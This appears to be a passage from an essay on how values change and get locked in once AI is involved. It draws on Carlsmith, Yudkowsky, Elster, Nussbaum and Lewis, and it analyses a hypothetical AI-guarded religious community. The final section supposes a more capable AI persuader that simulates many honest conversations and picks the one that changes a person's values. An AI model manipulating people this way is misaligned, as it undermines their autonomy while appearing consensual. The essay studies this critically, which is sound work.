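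Judging by the earlier self can also lead a person to distrust almost anyone whose values differ from hers. Some AI researchers think value is *fragile*, meaning that a small error in a goal can ruin the future if something powerful enough pursues it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example is a future without boredom, in which people repeat one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith points out that some of his own friends would accept that future. If such differences are enough to ruin the future, he could trust it only to himself as he is now. His friends would be as dangerous as a misaligned AI, and so would the person he will be next year, after he has read a good book or fallen in love.

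Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this. Carlsmith thinks the trouble comes partly from judging agents by what they would do with the whole universe if nobody could stop them, a test few people would pass. People with different values can live together partly because they never find out what their neighbours would do with total power. He therefore sees AI risk as partly a problem of the balance of power. Having several rival AIs wouldn't be enough to solve it, since they might all want worthless things, and anyone who wants something better needs enough power to protect it.

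### Neighbours who love paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a group of people whose main wish is to make paperclips. They obey the law, are kind to their neighbours and fill their garages with neatly stacked boxes of paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. A powerful AI with the same restraint would treat values different from its own decently, by letting people carry on with pursuits it found pointless.

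Suppose paperclip lovers work harder than everyone else, trade fairly and come to own most of the universe, while others keep a generous amount of space. Carlsmith would consider a universe full of paperclips a catastrophic waste. But he distinguishes losing a fair competition from having someone kill you and take your house, and thinks only the second justifies the kind of force people use in self-defence.

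Restraint has limits, since nobody may torture a child even in his own home. Carlsmith says people disagree about how much parents may otherwise control a child's life. He would also extend tolerance to AI systems with moral standing. If they live peacefully among us, he doesn't think different values alone justify denying them all influence.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a superintelligence should serve what people would want if they understood more. In his opening example, Fred asks for box A, thinking it holds a diamond he wants, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and a friend who hands him the empty box without telling him hasn't helped him.

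An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agreed. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent.

The proposal allows for moral progress, but it also requires trust in conclusions that people haven't reached yet. Yudkowsky uses *distance* to describe how far such a conclusion is from a person's present views. At a short distance, Fred would agree with the conclusion as soon as someone explained it. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance, his present self would find it incomprehensible. Reflection could also lead Fred to several different conclusions, which Yudkowsky calls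 *spread*.

He therefore thinks the AI should heed warnings more readily than instructions. Suppose our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake a great deal, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where humanity's choices are still unpredictable, it should leave the options open.

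*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical game would end. After years of schooling the hunter might share her curiosity, but the schooling would have given him new wants, and it is hard to say whether it would have revealed his values or replaced them. One adviser might send him to a philosophy seminar and another to church, each sure that he would come back wiser, so whoever chooses how he reflects strongly influences what he concludes.

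### Sour grapes

People can also come to want less because they can't have more. The political theorist Jon Elster called the resulting preferences *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title refers to the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this from a deliberate change of plan. A man who takes up chess because a ruined knee stops him playing football knows why he switched, while the fox doesn't notice why his preference changed.

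In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently, and then they began to demand improvements. A satisfaction survey taken before the programme would have been misleading.

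For the same reason, contentment among people who had lost their influence to AI would be weak evidence that they had lost nothing of value. They might say truthfully that they no longer wanted to make difficult decisions, but they might have stopped wanting to after years of being ignored.

This argument can be dangerous if misused. Richard Henry Pratt could have used it to tell Lakota parents that they valued their customs only because they had never known anything better. Nussbaum's answer is to protect what people are able to do rather than tell them what to want. For example, a fasting monk may eat as little as a starving man, but the monk could choose to eat more.

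### Three tests

These arguments suggest three questions to ask about a change of values.

**Did the change go through the person's own judgement?** In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith says it matters whether someone agreed to an influence, understood its possible effects, and was free to refuse it. The method matters too. He would let another agent try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by directly adjusting his brain cells. The fox's change of mind fails this test because he never considered the change.

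**Would the earlier self accept the change if informed?** Carlsmith asks this about Aristotle, and Yudkowsky wants an AI to work out something close to it. Under this test, a persuader can't use the changed person's satisfaction as proof that nothing was lost.

**Can the change be undone?** In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis worried about a generation that learned to shape human nature and so chose the values of everyone after it. In a passage quoted in *C. S. Lewis on value lock-in*, he wrote that the last people would be "most subject to the dead hand of the great planners and conditioners". Researchers now use the term *lock-in* for a state in which nobody can change a set of values or institutions any more. Carlsmith wants civilisation to become far wiser before it makes any irrevocable choices.

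Three ordinary changes show how the tests can come apart:

| Change | Own judgement? | Would the earlier self accept it? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man reads about factory farms and stops eating meat | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| A long-term prisoner stops wanting to go outside | No | No | Perhaps, after his release |
| A woman who never wanted children has a baby and loves him | Only partly | Perhaps not | Hardly |

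The mother does badly on all three tests, yet most people would call her love for her son a gain. A change can therefore fail the tests without being a loss. Failing them is still a reason for suspicion, and a stronger one when someone more powerful caused the change and benefits from it.

The third test also needs care, because people rarely unlearn what they have understood. Elster noted that a preference based on learning tends to last, while one that merely adapts to circumstances may reverse when the circumstances do. A man who has learned to love city life may still love it after moving back to his village, but he isn't locked in, because he can still hear the case for village life and choose it. The test should therefore depend on whether people keep the means to reconsider.

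### A congregation in the year 3000

Some AI safety researchers worry about a future in which religious communities use AI to shut out the rest of the world. Suppose AI never seizes power, no dictator emerges, and everyone has a comfortable income without working. AI labour is so cheap that it is worth using to manipulate anyone, and much of what people watch and read is designed to capture them. A pastor asks an AI system what this will do to his congregation. It answers that members will keep their faith if they use AI to defend it, and will gradually lose it if they don't.

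A community that rejects evolution might live apart from the rest of society and follow an AI's advice. The AI would write gripping novels that reflect the community's beliefs, teach its children excellent mathematics without ever mentioning evolution, and read every message so that it could step in at the first sign of doubt. Staying apart would make nobody poor, since nobody would need a job. If medicine had also ended ageing, the founders could still be in charge in the year 3000, teaching that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

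Communities have long tried to shield their children, but some children have always left. Suppose a community of 1,000 people has just enough children to replace itself and wins no converts. If 85 percent of each generation stay, roughly the Amish rate, about five people will remain after 33 generations, or around a thousand years. If AI raises the rate to 99.9 percent, about 967 will remain.

For the founders this is a success. Their values haven't changed, they understood what they were choosing, and their beliefs still govern how the community lives. If preserving values were all that mattered, other weak groups should copy the founders.

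The first test is harder to apply to their children. A girl in the community believes what her parents believe, but an AI removed every reason to doubt those beliefs before she could consider it. Her parents are right that the outside world is dangerous, and growing up there might not have been much better for her judgement, because media designed to capture her would have drawn her away.

The second test depends on an earlier self, which the child doesn't have. Carlsmith describes a young child as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent, so someone has to shape her before she can say what she wants. She will probably be glad of her upbringing when she grows up, but so would almost anyone raised to hold the values they hold. One could instead ask what she would believe if she had studied geology, but her parents would object that losing her faith wouldn't make her wiser.

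Such communities may not open up by themselves once their members have had time to think, though optimists expect them to. Many people care more about a belief at the centre of their lives than about the principle that beliefs should follow the evidence. If an AI told them their faith was mistaken, they might keep the faith and switch to an AI that agreed with them.

The third test gives different results for one child and for the community. A girl of ten who has never heard of evolution can still learn about it at twenty, but she could not forget it once she had understood it, which is a reason to wait. But if the AI catches every doubt for centuries and the founders never die, nobody inside the community will ever be able to change its values. Those values are then locked in, even if the community is small and everyone outside it is free.

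The parents' sincerity doesn't prevent this. Lewis contrasted old birds teaching young ones to fly with a poultry-keeper who shapes birds for purposes they know nothing about. The parents are like the old birds, because they believe God's law binds them as much as their children. Yet they have more power over later generations than any parents Lewis could have known.

Outsiders could break up the community and educate the children themselves, but that would repeat what Pratt did at Carlisle. A milder rule would let parents teach what they like, as long as every member could read freely from the age of 18 and leave without losing her income. The founders might object that even this would eventually destroy the community, and they would be right if families stayed small and members left at the same rate as the Amish do. No rule can give each new generation a real chance to leave and also guarantee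 that the community will survive. The chance to leave should take priority, because people who have it can still choose to keep the faith.

### If the persuader is much more capable

A much more capable AI might be able to get almost any change past the first two tests. It could explain everything, use only true statements and ask for consent at each step, and still lead a person to the values it had chosen, just by selecting which facts she heard and in what order.

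Suppose a woman would accept a certain change in her values after only 1 in 100 of the honest conversations she might have about it. A persuader that could simulate her reactions to 500 of these conversations, picked at random, would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one that worked, and could then have that conversation with her. She would have approved the change by her own judgement, and her earlier self would have accepted it after hearing only true information. The persuasion-trained chatbots in the British experiments already did something similar on a small scale, one reply at a time.

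Both tests need to be stricter to deal with this. Her agreement means much more if most honest routes would have led her to it, not just the one the persuader picked. Yudkowsky's idea of spread applies here, because if different ways of informing her lead to very different conclusions, no single one can be called what she really wanted. In practice, she could hear from advisers with opposing aims or let someone other than the persuader choose the order of the arguments. But if all the advisers were far more capable than she was, she would still need at least one of them to be on her side.

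If the persuader could have convinced her of the opposite just as easily, her agreement is weak evidence about which view is right for her. A good teacher could also mislead a pupil, but we trust the teacher because we think she wouldn't. Trusting an AI in the same way requires knowing its goals, which is again the problem of alignment.

The third test is harder to defeat by argument, because outsiders can check some of it without judging who is right. They can see whether a law has an expiry date, whether anyone still teaches an old language, and whether members of a community can leave. But people also have to want to go back. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob could stop watching conspiracy videos at any time, but once he has changed, he doesn't want to.

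Undoing a bad change may therefore depend on people whom the persuader never reached. It would help if a society put off permanent decisions until it had heard from people who hadn't used the AI that recommended those decisions. Closed communities could also be useful to everyone else, because their members would remember another way to live. The congregation in the year 3000 would be less useful in this way, because an AI chose everything its members know.
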